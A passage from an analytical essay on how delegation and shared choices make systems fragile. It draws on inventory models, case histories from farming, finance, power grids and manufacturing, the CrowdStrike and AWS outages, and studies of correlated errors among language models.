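Company data also can't show how a national economy would have fared with fuller warehouses. Ortiz estimates this with a model in which firms choose whether to adopt just-in-time production, when to order and how much to make. The model then receives an unexpected shock that matches the fall in American GDP in 2020. The 2022 and 2023 versions compare different economies and use different shocks:

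| Version | Comparison economy | Shock | Extra fall in output with more lean firms | Gain in welfare in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No just-in-time production | Productivity falls | 0.4 percentage points | 1.4% |
| 2023 | Patterns of 1971 to 1989 | Placing an order costs more | 1.7 points | 0.38% |
| 2023 | Patterns of 1971 to 1989 | Placing an order and making materials both cost more | About 1 point | 0.38% |

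In all three cases the leaner economy loses more output from the same shock, so it is more fragile. The difference depends on the shock, and is largest in the version where the whole shock is difficulty placing orders, because that is when stocks are most useful. The pandemic also closed workplaces and shifted demand from services to goods, so no single row measures the output lost in it. In the 2022 version, some firms run out of materials and stop, while others use what they have more slowly in case they can't get more. Players in the beer game hoarded for a similar reason.

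The 2022 version finds that lean production leaves people better off despite the greater fragility, even with a shock as large as the pandemic. Productivity in making materials would have to fall by almost 14%, about ten times as much as in the simulated pandemic, before lean production left people worse off.

### Whether buffers are too small

That result leaves the third claim open, because it compares an economy with just-in-time production to one without it. Society might still be better off if firms kept somewhat more stock than they choose to. The model also leaves out most of the reasons theorists give for under-investment, since its markets are perfectly competitive and its firms don't depend on one another through long chains. Ortiz acknowledges that a fuller network or imperfect competition could change the conclusion about welfare.

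Evidence that damage spreads from suppliers to customers is necessary to show that buffers are too small, but it isn't enough. Researchers would also have to compare the cost of a little more protection with what it saves everyone. Suppose a flood has a 5% chance each year of costing a supplier $10 million and its customers $24 million, the same ratio that Barrot and Sauvagnat found for sales. A barrier that prevents this damage costs $1 million a year. It would save the supplier an average of $0.5 million a year and the customers $1.2 million, so it is worth building overall, but the supplier would lose money by paying for it alone.

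A single customer that bore the whole $24 million loss could profitably pay for the barrier itself, and no externality would remain. If forty customers shared the loss equally, each would save only $30,000 a year and would rather the others paid, so the supplier would probably not build the barrier.

Each supplier in Barrot and Sauvagnat's study had at least one customer that took more than 10% of its sales, so bargaining over protection should have been easier for these firms than for most. Disasters that hit the suppliers still did a lot of damage to their customers. Perhaps the firms failed to agree on protection, or perhaps it would have cost more than it saved. We can't tell which from data on losses alone, because they omit the price of the safeguards that firms decided against.

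### Recovery and relocation

World trade in goods fell steeply in the spring of 2020, during the pandemic, and was back at about its earlier level by the end of the year. People who doubt that modern supply chains are fragile often cite this quick recovery. It is good evidence of resilience but weaker evidence of robustness, because trade did fall before it recovered, and large government payments to households and firms kept up demand for goods.

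Firms also adapt after a shock. The discussion paper version of Carvalho and colleagues' study found that firms with trading partners in the earthquake area tended to form new links. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *restructuring supply chains for a turbulent future*, a summary of research on American import records from 2019 to 2021, the pandemic led companies that had relied heavily on one region to add suppliers elsewhere. Ortiz notes that American inventories rose after the last two recessions, and interprets this as firms reassessing the risk of keeping stocks low. The precipice model doesn't allow for such changes in the months after a shock, so it may overstate how long a collapse would last. Sometimes firms find substitutes within days, as Toyota did after a fire in 1997 (described below).

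Bonadio and colleagues found, in a model published in 2021, that bringing production home, the lesson many politicians drew from the pandemic, would not have reduced the losses. Lockdowns closed domestic suppliers as well as foreign ones, so a country that gave up foreign inputs would have depended more on domestic factories that were also closed. In its 2025 *Supply Chain Resilience Review*, the OECD is also sceptical of relocation as a general remedy. Concentrating production at home can increase the danger from a local disaster. A Japanese manufacturer with a second supplier abroad would have been better protected in 2011 than one with two suppliers in Fukushima.

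These findings are evidence against one remedy, but not against the claim that thin buffers do harm. A factory's own stock helps wherever its suppliers are. Import records list where a part was shipped from but not who made its materials, so they can't show whether new suppliers are independent of the old ones.

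## Case histories from farming, finance, electricity and manufacturing

Company statistics rarely include how firms assessed their managers or which safeguards they rejected, but investigators who study a single failure in detail can often find out. The same questions apply to each of the five cases below: who delegated what to whom, what the objective left out, whether many others made the same choice, what the shock was, and whether the omission caused the damage or only accompanied it.

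### The corn blight of 1970

To produce hybrid maize, a seed firm plants two inbred lines side by side and lets one pollinate the other. Workers used to pull the pollen-shedding tassels off the seed-bearing line so that it couldn't pollinate itself. Texas cytoplasm made this work unnecessary by making the tassels sterile. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a maize plant inherits it only from its seed-bearing parent. By the 1960s most maize in the Corn Belt, the main maize-growing region of the United States, came from lines that carried Texas cytoplasm, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

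Farmers left the choice of cytoplasm to the seed firms. A farmer who compares seed on yield and price rewards the firm that saves on labour, but neither yield nor price reflects how many other fields contain the same cytoplasm. The number of hybrids on sale gave a misleading impression of diversity, because the hybrids varied in their nuclear genes but most had the same cytoplasm. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes Art Hooker of the University of Illinois, who wrote in the spring of 1970 that the hybrids were genetically varied because breeders used many different inbred lines.

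The shock was race T, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Americans considered the disease minor until 1969, when race T adapted to maize with Texas cytoplasm (Bauer, *The Corn Blight Problem*). Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the damage at 15% of the crop, worth $1.0 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) gives 16%, or about $8 billion in current dollars, and AgWeb estimates 25%.

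The cytoplasm was clearly one cause, because race T did far more damage to plants that carried it than to others. How much of the loss it caused is less certain. A reader replying to Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) gives more weight to the weather, and suggests that resistant varieties may have covered as much as half the acreage. If only half the acreage was susceptible, a national loss of 15% means those fields lost about 30%. According to NDSU's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, a set of university teaching notes, nearly all the cytoplasm breeders used for male sterility was the Texas type.

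An epidemic needs both suitable weather and susceptible plants, so weather and cytoplasm aren't rival explanations. Smith, Bubeck and Jones (2007), who worked for the seed firm Pioneer, report losses of 50% in some states in *Crop Genetic Vulnerability 35 Years after T-Cytoplasm*. They think losses would have been much worse without dry weather in the north and west.

It's harder to decide whether the seed firms had an incomplete objective or an incomplete list of dangers. Don Duvick, Pioneer's chief corn breeder, said in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders hadn't known about the susceptibility. If so, their list of dangers was incomplete, like that of the forester who places firebreaks only where sparks have fallen before. But Bruns says race T was discovered in the Philippines in 1961, so there was a warning nine years before the epidemic. Even without knowing about any particular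 fungus, a firm could have seen that one cytoplasm in most fields was a common point of failure. But a firm that chose to detassel part of its crop would have paid the full cost, while much of the benefit, a slower epidemic, would have gone to farmers who bought from its competitors.

The epidemic lasted only one year. The maize system was fragile to race T but fairly resilient, partly because breeders had kept plants with ordinary cytoplasm for a different purpose. A sterile line can't pollinate itself, so breeders need a fertile version with ordinary cytoplasm to maintain it. They could produce resistant seed from this material, although workers had to detassel the plants by hand again and the new hybrids didn't perform as well as the old ones.

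### Funds that held the same shares

Investors in quantitative hedge funds delegate to managers, who delegate the choice of shares to computer models. The managers judge the models mostly by returns and by risk, which they estimate from past prices. Past prices don't show how many other funds hold the same shares.

Suppose a fund has $100 of its investors' money. It buys $400 of shares that its model rates as cheap. It also borrows and sells $400 of shares that the model rates as expensive, which it will have to buy back later. If the whole market falls by 5%, the fund loses $20 on the cheap shares and gains $20 on the expensive ones. Suppose instead that another fund with the same positions has to close them. It sells the cheap shares, which lowers their price by 2%, and buys back the expensive ones, which raises their price by 2%. The first fund loses $8 on each side, a total of $16 or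 16% of its investors' money, although the market has hardly moved.

*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011) argues that something like this happened in the week of 6 August 2007. Problems in the credit markets had probably forced some funds with several kinds of investment to raise cash by selling shares, which are easy to sell. Other funds lost money on the same positions and had to reduce their own, as in the feedback between falling prices and risk limits described earlier. From 8 August, some of the traders who normally buy when others need to sell temporarily withdrew their capital. The paper's 2007 version reports losses for the month of between 5% and 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", although even one move of that size would practically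 never happen if the bank's model of risk were right.

Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo had to infer what the funds did. They applied some standard strategies to actual share prices and looked for times when the strategies would have lost money together. From this pattern, they conjectured that there was a brief burst of selling between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m.

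Cliff Asness, whose firm AQR was among those that lost money, also blamed forced selling and not bad stock picking. His first piece of evidence, in a paper that Time quotes, is the size of the moves. A manager has an interest in that explanation, but the prices support it. Many of the losses reversed on Friday 10 August, as one would expect if forced sales had pushed prices away from their usual level. Bad news about the companies would have kept prices down. Funds that had cut their positions during the week to limit further losses missed part of the rebound, which made some of their losses permanent.

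The similarity of the portfolios therefore probably caused most of the damage, which was limited. About 75% of some 2,600 hedge funds lost money that month, according to CFO, but the average loss was about 1.4%. The worst of the selling ended within a week, without a public rescue.

### Pension schemes with the same hedge

Many British employers promised their workers a fixed pension. When interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to pay its future pensions, so trustees often hedge with long-dated government bonds, or *gilts*, whose prices then rise. To free money for other investments, many schemes delegated this hedging to managers of *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds, which borrowed to buy more gilts than their capital alone could buy.

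Suppose a fund holds £100 of gilts, bought with £30 of its own capital and £70 of loans, and that gilt prices fall by 20% for each percentage-point rise in yields. If yields rise by 0.8 points, the gilts are worth £84 and the capital shrinks to £14. To restore its original ratio of capital to gilts, the fund must either sell about £37 of gilts, leaving £47, or ask the pension schemes for more cash. The schemes may be unable to produce the cash in time even if they are no poorer, since the present cost of their future pensions has fallen too.

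Gilt yields rose by 0.8 percentage points over four days in September 2022, after the government announced £45 billion of tax cuts and spending increases, Benefits Canada reported. The rise threatened to use up many LDI funds' capital cushions. The funds would then have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, according to a letter to Parliament from Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England. They would all have been selling at once, in a market where trading in such gilts had recently averaged only £12 billion a day. On 27 September alone, 30-year yields rose by 0.67 points between morning and evening.

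The next day the Bank began to buy gilts, offering to buy up to £5 billion a day over thirteen days, or £65 billion in all. According to The Paypers' *Bank of England to support market functioning*, the first eight auctions used only about £5 billion, and the Bank then said it was prepared to raise the daily limit. It also accepted a wider range of assets as security for loans to banks, so that they could lend to LDI funds. By 14 October it had bought £19.3 billion of gilts, as the Bank of England (2023) told the Treasury. Over roughly the same period LDI funds sold about £23 billion, according to Pensions Age's *£23bn sold by LDI funds amid 2022 volatility; pooled funds 'forced sellers'*. The Bank spent less than a third of what it had first offered, so its promise to buy probably accounted for much of the intervention's effect.

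LDI funds held cushions against a fall in prices, but their managers had prepared for smaller moves and for a market in which they could sell. A cushion that is large enough when one fund has to sell may be too small when they all do. Delegation also slowed the response, because the manager could see that the fund needed cash but the trustees controlled it. This was especially awkward in pooled funds, where one manager deals with many schemes. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, described these funds as "forced sellers".

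The government's announcement would have lowered gilt prices even if no pension scheme had borrowed. But a scheme that owned its gilts outright could have waited, because it had no lender to repay. Borrowing turned a paper loss into a need to sell, and because the schemes held similar positions, their sales were dangerous for everyone. The Bank told Parliament that without its purchases a "self-reinforcing spiral" could have wiped out many LDI funds, The Independent reported. The Bank was defending its own decision, and nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, but its claim is plausible when £50 billion of sales is compared with £12 billion of daily trading. This case is weaker evidence of fragility to a *small* shock, because yields rose exceptionally fast.

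### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Estimates of the number of people affected range from 47 million to nearly 60 million. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. Some were from Spain, but the two who led the panel came from unaffected operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of interacting causes, most of them related to voltage control.

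Grid operators control voltage largely through *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, while equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Operators need this equipment close to where voltage is changing. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that lines can themselves produce reactive power when they carry little current, so a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage. In the OPA grid model overloaded lines start the cascade, whereas in Spain the lines carried too little. The failure developed as follows:

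1. Between 12:03 and 12:22 there were two periods of oscillation in the grid. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. This left less power on each line and raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits.
2. From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. They absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to output, so they also absorbed less, and voltage rose.
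3. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which removed 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW and then 928 MW followed in the next 21 seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest.
4. The loss of generation caused frequency to fall, and automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance. This removed still more absorption. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had separated from the rest of Europe and all supply had failed.

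The initial 500 MW was about 2% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain lost. A grid that fails completely after so small a disturbance is fragile in the strict sense. The automatic defences worked as intended, but their designers had built them mainly to handle a shortage of generation.

Red Eléctrica relied on the owners of power plants to control voltage, and had set them different tasks under the national rules. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, describes what the rules required and what plants earned by following them:

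| | Conventional plants | Wind and solar plants |
|---|---|---|
| Task when voltage was high | Absorb reactive power up to a set limit | Absorb in fixed proportion to output, whatever the voltage |
| Test of compliance | On target in at least 75% of each hour's samples | Ratio within a fixed band each hour |
| Payment | Paid for voltage control | No payment for reacting to changes in voltage |
| Penalty | None, because nobody had written the penalty scheme | Penalties for hourly breaches |
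| On 28 April | Several large plants fell short | Nearly 22% of the 850 plants with the highest output missed their obligations |

The hourly test didn't measure how quickly plants responded. A conventional plant could miss its target for fifteen minutes in every hour and still comply, but only 78 seconds passed between the first rise in voltage and the final collapse. One plant moved towards its target too slowly, and another stayed at a lower setting because Red Eléctrica hadn't sent the instruction it had sent on similar days. Morão attributes these failures to the design of the rules, not to negligence.

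Red Eléctrica's own incentives may have been incomplete too. Only ten or eleven conventional plants were controlling voltage that day, the lowest number of the year. A unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. According to Gouverneur's presentation on the investigation, the operator replaced it overnight but judged in the morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. Morão, drawing on Batlle and colleagues, reports that the operator had an incentive linked to how much energy it contracted for voltage control and not to reliability. The wider cost of managing such constraints had risen from €240 million in 2019 to €1.2 billion in 2024, and critics complained of too much caution. These pressures make the decision understandable, but don't prove that the incentive caused it. Red Eléctrica ordered another plant to start after the second period of oscillation,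 but starting takes about 90 minutes and the grid failed about ten minutes later.

Spain had unused equipment that could absorb reactive power. At 12:33:00, 2,700 units of capacity in *shunt reactors*, coils built for this purpose, were not connected in the south. The failure near Granada had removed only 165 units of absorption. But staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and they had disconnected some of them minutes earlier when the oscillations lowered the voltage. Wind and solar plants could also have reacted to voltage, but the rules did not provide for this. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica had identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change, which Agora Energiewende says had been pending since 2021. This buffer was therefore missing because the rules left available equipment idle, not because somebody had removed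 equipment to save money.

Two findings suggest that poor voltage control helped cause the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, in the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more *inertia*, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe. The second finding is a rough comparison with Portugal, where wind and solar plants above 1 MW help control voltage and no generator disconnected until the failure in Spain brought down the whole peninsula's grid. Portugal also keeps its high-voltage grid within tighter limits, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its rules for wind and solar plants.

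Many plants had similar weaknesses. The rules put wind and solar plants in the same fixed mode, and some owners had set their equipment to disconnect at voltages below the required limit. Groups of plants also shared private connections to the grid, so a single overvoltage could disconnect them all. How much each weakness contributed is still uncertain. The panel couldn't establish why certain units disconnected because some owners had no fault records, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). In April 2026 Spain's regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and several power companies, and in August Bialek reported that the results weren't yet known.

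Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, with help from hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power and from connections to France and Morocco. Red Eléctrica began allowing renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. Giving wind and solar plants a more complete set of tasks should make the grid more robust without requiring fewer of them.

### The fire at Aisin

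Early on Saturday, 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed production lines at an Aisin Seiki plant in Kariya, Japan. The lines made a small valve that controls the pressure on a car's rear brakes. *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1998) reports that Aisin made 99% of the valves that Toyota used. Aisin offered good quality at low cost, and Toyota kept little stock, with accounts ranging from a few hours' supply to about three days'.

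Within days Toyota had to close most of its assembly lines. It couldn't finish a car without the valve, just as firms in the precipice model can't produce without every essential input. Production fell behind by roughly 70,000 vehicles, though Toyota later made up much of this with overtime. The omitted buffers did cause damage, but the plants reopened after about two days, while many observers had expected them to stay closed for weeks.

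Aisin asked other firms for help almost at once and gave them drawings of the valves. More than 200 firms took part. Some supplied tools and materials, and about sixty machined the valves. Most of these had never made the part and lacked Aisin's specialised equipment, so they adapted general-purpose machines. The Wall Street Journal's Valerie Reitman reported in 1997 that Brother Industries, best known for sewing machines, spent about 500 hours of labour refitting one machine to make 40 valves a day. Many firms sent their valves to Aisin, which inspected them before they went to Toyota. Toyota directed little of this work, and the firms began without first negotiating a price. Toyota later paid its main suppliers about ¥15 billion in compensation.

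Lean production helped the recovery in some ways. When Toyota stopped, its suppliers soon had to stop too, because they had nowhere to send their parts. This left them with idle workers and machines, and a strong reason to get Toyota running again. Nishiguchi and Beaudet also stress the firms' long practice in solving production problems together. A supplier that expected to work with Toyota for decades could trust that it would eventually be paid. An ordinary contract for cheap valves would not have mentioned these advantages.

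The case is good evidence that a system can be efficient and resilient without being robust to the loss of one plant. It doesn't show that small stocks themselves made the network resilient, since Toyota could have had the same close relations with its suppliers while keeping a week's supply of valves in a warehouse. The fire also hit only one site, so hundreds of nearby firms were free to help. An earthquake might have stopped many of them too. A sewing-machine maker can learn to machine a valve within days, but it would need longer to learn to make a product such as sterile intravenous fluid.

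### Comparing the cases

The four disasters support the third step of the argument, that many delegates do the same thing, better than they support the first. Managers had often thought about risk, and the pension funds held buffers against it. Most misjudged the kind or size of the shock, or didn't account for what others would do at the same time. Only the Spanish case clearly includes a written score that left out something vital, the speed of a plant's response. Better objectives for individual delegates would probably have helped most there, and least among the hedge funds, because one fund could have sold its shares early but couldn't have made the others sell.

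In every case, recovery depended on someone or something outside the common pattern. Breeders still had ordinary cytoplasm, and the Bank of England could buy gilts when LDI funds had to sell. France and Morocco still had power. Those who helped Toyota had machines that didn't depend on Aisin's plant. This fits the theory of shared choices, in which even a few independent alternatives reduce the chance that everything fails together.

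Case histories are a biased sample, because people remember disasters and nobody keeps a list of the lean systems that didn't fail. Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems are lean, 100 have large buffers, and 1% of each kind fails. Nine of the ten failures will be in lean systems, although leanness made no difference to the failure rate. If 2% of lean systems fail and the rate for buffered ones stays at 1%, 18 of the 19 failures will be in lean systems. A historian who studies only a handful of failures could hardly tell these situations apart. The Aisin fire doesn't correct the bias, because it became famous for how surprising the recovery was.

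Hindsight is another problem, because every objective leaves something out, and an investigator who knows how a system failed can nearly always find an omission that seems to explain it. A fairer test would start from a list of shocks, such as every major fire at a sole supplier over twenty years, and count how many stopped production at the supplier's customers, and for how long. Case histories can't show how often efficient systems fail, but they can show how a failure happened, and comparisons within a case, such as the one between Spain and Portugal, can strengthen a claim about its cause.

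| Case | Who delegated to whom | What the objective left out | Did many make the same choice? | Shock | Did the omission cause the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn blight, 1970 | Farmers to seed firms | Diversity of cytoplasm | Yes, most seed firms | New strain of fungus | Yes, together with the weather |
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Investors to managers and their models | How many others held the same shares | Yes, as far as simulations can show | Forced sales after losses in credit markets | Probably, for most of it |
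| UK pensions, 2022 | Trustees to LDI managers | Other funds' sales, and the time needed to raise cash | Yes, similar hedges with borrowed money | Very fast rise in gilt yields | Partly: it amplified a large shock |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Grid operator to plant owners | Speed of response, and reaction to voltage | Yes, partly because the rules required it | Small fall in output when voltage was rising | Yes, with several other causes |
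| Aisin fire, 1997 | Toyota to one valve maker | A second source and larger stocks | Not needed: one plant made nearly all the valves | Fire at a single plant | Yes, but other firms soon contained it |

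## Shared software and AI models in use

It is easier to tell which parties depended on the same thing in a software failure than in a crop failure or a blackout, where investigators have to work this out afterwards. A software supplier knows how many machines run its product before anything goes wrong, and often publishes an account of the fault. Software failures are therefore good evidence for the third step of the argument, that many delegates make the same choice, but weaker evidence that an incomplete objective led to the failure.

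### An update that crashed eight million computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows machines restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The failure took television stations off the air, disrupted air travel and forced hospitals to cancel appointments, as The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports. Hospitals and television stations hardly depend on each other, but they failed together because they had the same supplier.

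Each customer had good reasons to choose that supplier. Attack methods change quickly, and a company that collects data from many customers can learn from an attack on one and protect the others, so the product improves as more organisations use it. Falcon also runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe almost everything and start early enough to catch malicious programs that launch with the computer. But if a program in the kernel crashes, it can bring down the whole machine.

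CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update format that had 21 fields of data, while the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier updates in this format accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. CrowdStrike's tests also accepted any value there, so they didn't catch the missing field. The July update was the first to look for a particular value there, and the program crashed when it tried to read data that didn't exist.

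This was a plain error, and it had global effects because machines around the world ran the same component. CrowdStrike also hadn't released the update in stages. If it had started with 1% of the machines that later crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million, provided somebody noticed in time. Staging leaves the remaining machines without new protection for a while. In this case the delay would probably have done little harm, since CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as a way to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

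Describing speed as the proxy here and stability as the omitted attribute would require evidence on how CrowdStrike scored its engineers. Even an engineer with a complete objective could have miscounted the fields.

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS don't use the faulty file and were not affected. A hospital whose booking system and back-up both ran Falcon on Windows could have lost both, while a back-up on Linux would have kept working. Most organisations use one system throughout because it is cheaper to maintain and staff need to learn only one.

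### Fifteen hours without part of the cloud

In October 2025 the largest region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, had an outage of about 15 hours. Thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it began. DynamoDB is a database that many customers and other AWS services use. To find it, their computers look up its address in a directory, which AWS updates automatically. Three independent copies of the updating program run in separate locations, so that the failure of one doesn't stop the updates. The fault developed as follows:

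1. One copy fell far behind while it was applying an old list of addresses.
2. Another copy applied a newer list and then began to delete lists that were long out of date.
3. The slow copy replaced the newer list with its old one. It had checked that its list was the latest, but only before the delay.
4. The other copy deleted the old list, which was now in use. The directory had no address left for the database, and the program couldn't repair it.

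The three copies protected AWS against a program that stopped, but not against one that was slow. Like the forester in the simulations, the designers had an incomplete list of dangers. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that anybody removed a safeguard to save money.

Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but full recovery took about twelve hours more. During the outage, the system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with many of the physical machines it manages. It then tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts expired before it could finish them, and each expired attempt created more work.

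Suppose a system can handle 100 requests a minute, and each request expires after ten minutes. If 5,000 arrive together, the first 1,000 succeed. The other 4,000 expire and are sent again as new requests, which join the back of the queue. If the system still works through the expired requests first, this takes 40 minutes, by which time the new ones have expired too. The system stays busy but makes no more progress until somebody clears the queue. AWS's engineers cleared it by restarting the affected machines.

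Automatic checks meant to remove faulty equipment from service then caused further trouble by also removing some healthy equipment, because its network settings hadn't arrived yet. Engineers had to switch off part of the checks to restore the lost capacity.

For a single customer, AWS was still a sensible choice. It adds capacity and replaces failed hardware automatically, which few customers could do as well themselves. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in another region could still use them, although the copies lagged behind the originals. But some dependencies on the failed region were hard to see. For an hour and a half, users of Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't run queries with one common type of login anywhere in the world, because the service relied on a component in the failed region. A customer who had moved to another region for safety could have had the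 same problem there.

### Harmless actions that combine into a harmful one

One AWS program applied a list and the other deleted an old one, both normally harmless actions. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a general account of failures that no single agent would cause alone. In one type, which Manheim calls *accidental steering*, several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate, and together they push it to a point where their proxies no longer match their goals.

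In one of his models, each agent *i* controls a number *x*ᵢ, and its proxy is to make that number larger. Let *S* be the sum of these numbers. The agent's true goal is worth *a* + *S* if *S* is at or below a threshold *T*, and *a* − *S* if *S* is above it. Suppose there are ten agents, *a* is 10 and *T* is 100. If each agent sets its number to 10, the sum is 100 and the goal is worth 110 to everyone. If one agent then raises its number to 11, the sum is 101 and the value falls to −91.

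The agents all have the same true goal, so their interests don't conflict. They fail because each sees only its own number. If they could all see the sum, and each cared about the true goal, they would stop at 100. Manheim's real-world example of overfishing is harder to solve because it also involves an externality. Each group keeps its own catch, but all of them suffer when the fish population collapses, and better information would not remove that externality.

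The model assumes a threshold, so it shows how individually harmless actions could together cause harm, but not how often real systems have a threshold that such actions could cross.

Simple feedback can produce a similar result without any threshold. Manheim describes two automated sellers on Amazon whose rules drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose seller A always charges 1% less than seller B, and B always charges 30% more than A. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29, so a $100 book costs about $30 million after fifty rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a rival with a fixed price. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% would instead drive the price down.

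The mechanism of the AWS outage resembles accidental steering, but the outage is closer to an ordinary coordination fault because neither program was over-optimising a score. Manheim's other categories include several kinds of deliberate manipulation, as well as agents with compatible goals that waste resources by competing, as scientists do when they spend their time on grant applications.

Manheim thinks that designs such as quantilizers, which limit how hard each agent optimises, can prevent an individual agent from overoptimising by accident, but not failures that arise from interaction between agents. In the ten-agent model, an agent that stops at 11 is quite moderate, yet ten such agents together exceed the threshold. Manheim judged that the failures seen by the time he wrote had caused little disruption, and expected worse ones as agents became more sophisticated.

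### How often AI models make the same mistake

Several firms can use different AI models and still fail together if the models make the same errors. Bommasani and colleagues in 2022, and Toups and colleagues in 2023, studied whether models built from the same components tend to produce correlated results, and were concerned about applicants whom every employer's model rejects. That work mostly predates the wide use of language models.

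Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 language models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would give 33%. On another set, with more options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

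Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if every firm had ranked applicants at random. But random ranking is an odd ideal, because the firms were all filling the same job and perfect judgement would have led them all to reject the same 75%. The 20% therefore shows that the models' rankings overlap, but not that these applicants were misjudged.

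Unrelated models can also fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose two such models each get 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and half the questions are of each kind. Each model is wrong 40% of the time. Both are wrong on 25% of questions, rather than the 16% expected if their errors were independent, because both make most of their errors on the hard half.

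*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) adjusts for how hard each question is and how tempting each wrong answer is. Much of the correlation in Kim and colleagues' data then disappears, and some of it turns slightly negative. But Jo and colleagues have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will just look hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost independent, and the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

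The right adjustment depends on the question. A hospital that relies on several models is exposed to harm when they all fail, whether the cause is a shared weakness or a hard case, so the unadjusted figures matter more for measuring that exposure. The adjusted figures help to show whether replacing one model with another would reduce it.

Two later studies suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models and corrects each pair's shared errors for how often the other 36 give the same wrong answers. It estimates how different two models are by compressing their writing together, since texts with similar patterns compress better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors average 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for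 the most different, so variety helps but doesn't eliminate the correlation. The correction may also hide some shared errors, because it discounts a mistake that all 38 models make as a tempting answer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, study models that judge which of two responses is better. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

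*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, that is 3/2.12, or 1.4. On 400 pairs of responses, the results were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
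| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges each err on 8% of pairs, both would err on 0.64%, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the small models, left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged on this test. But each of the three made only about 32 errors, so the true correlation could be from roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

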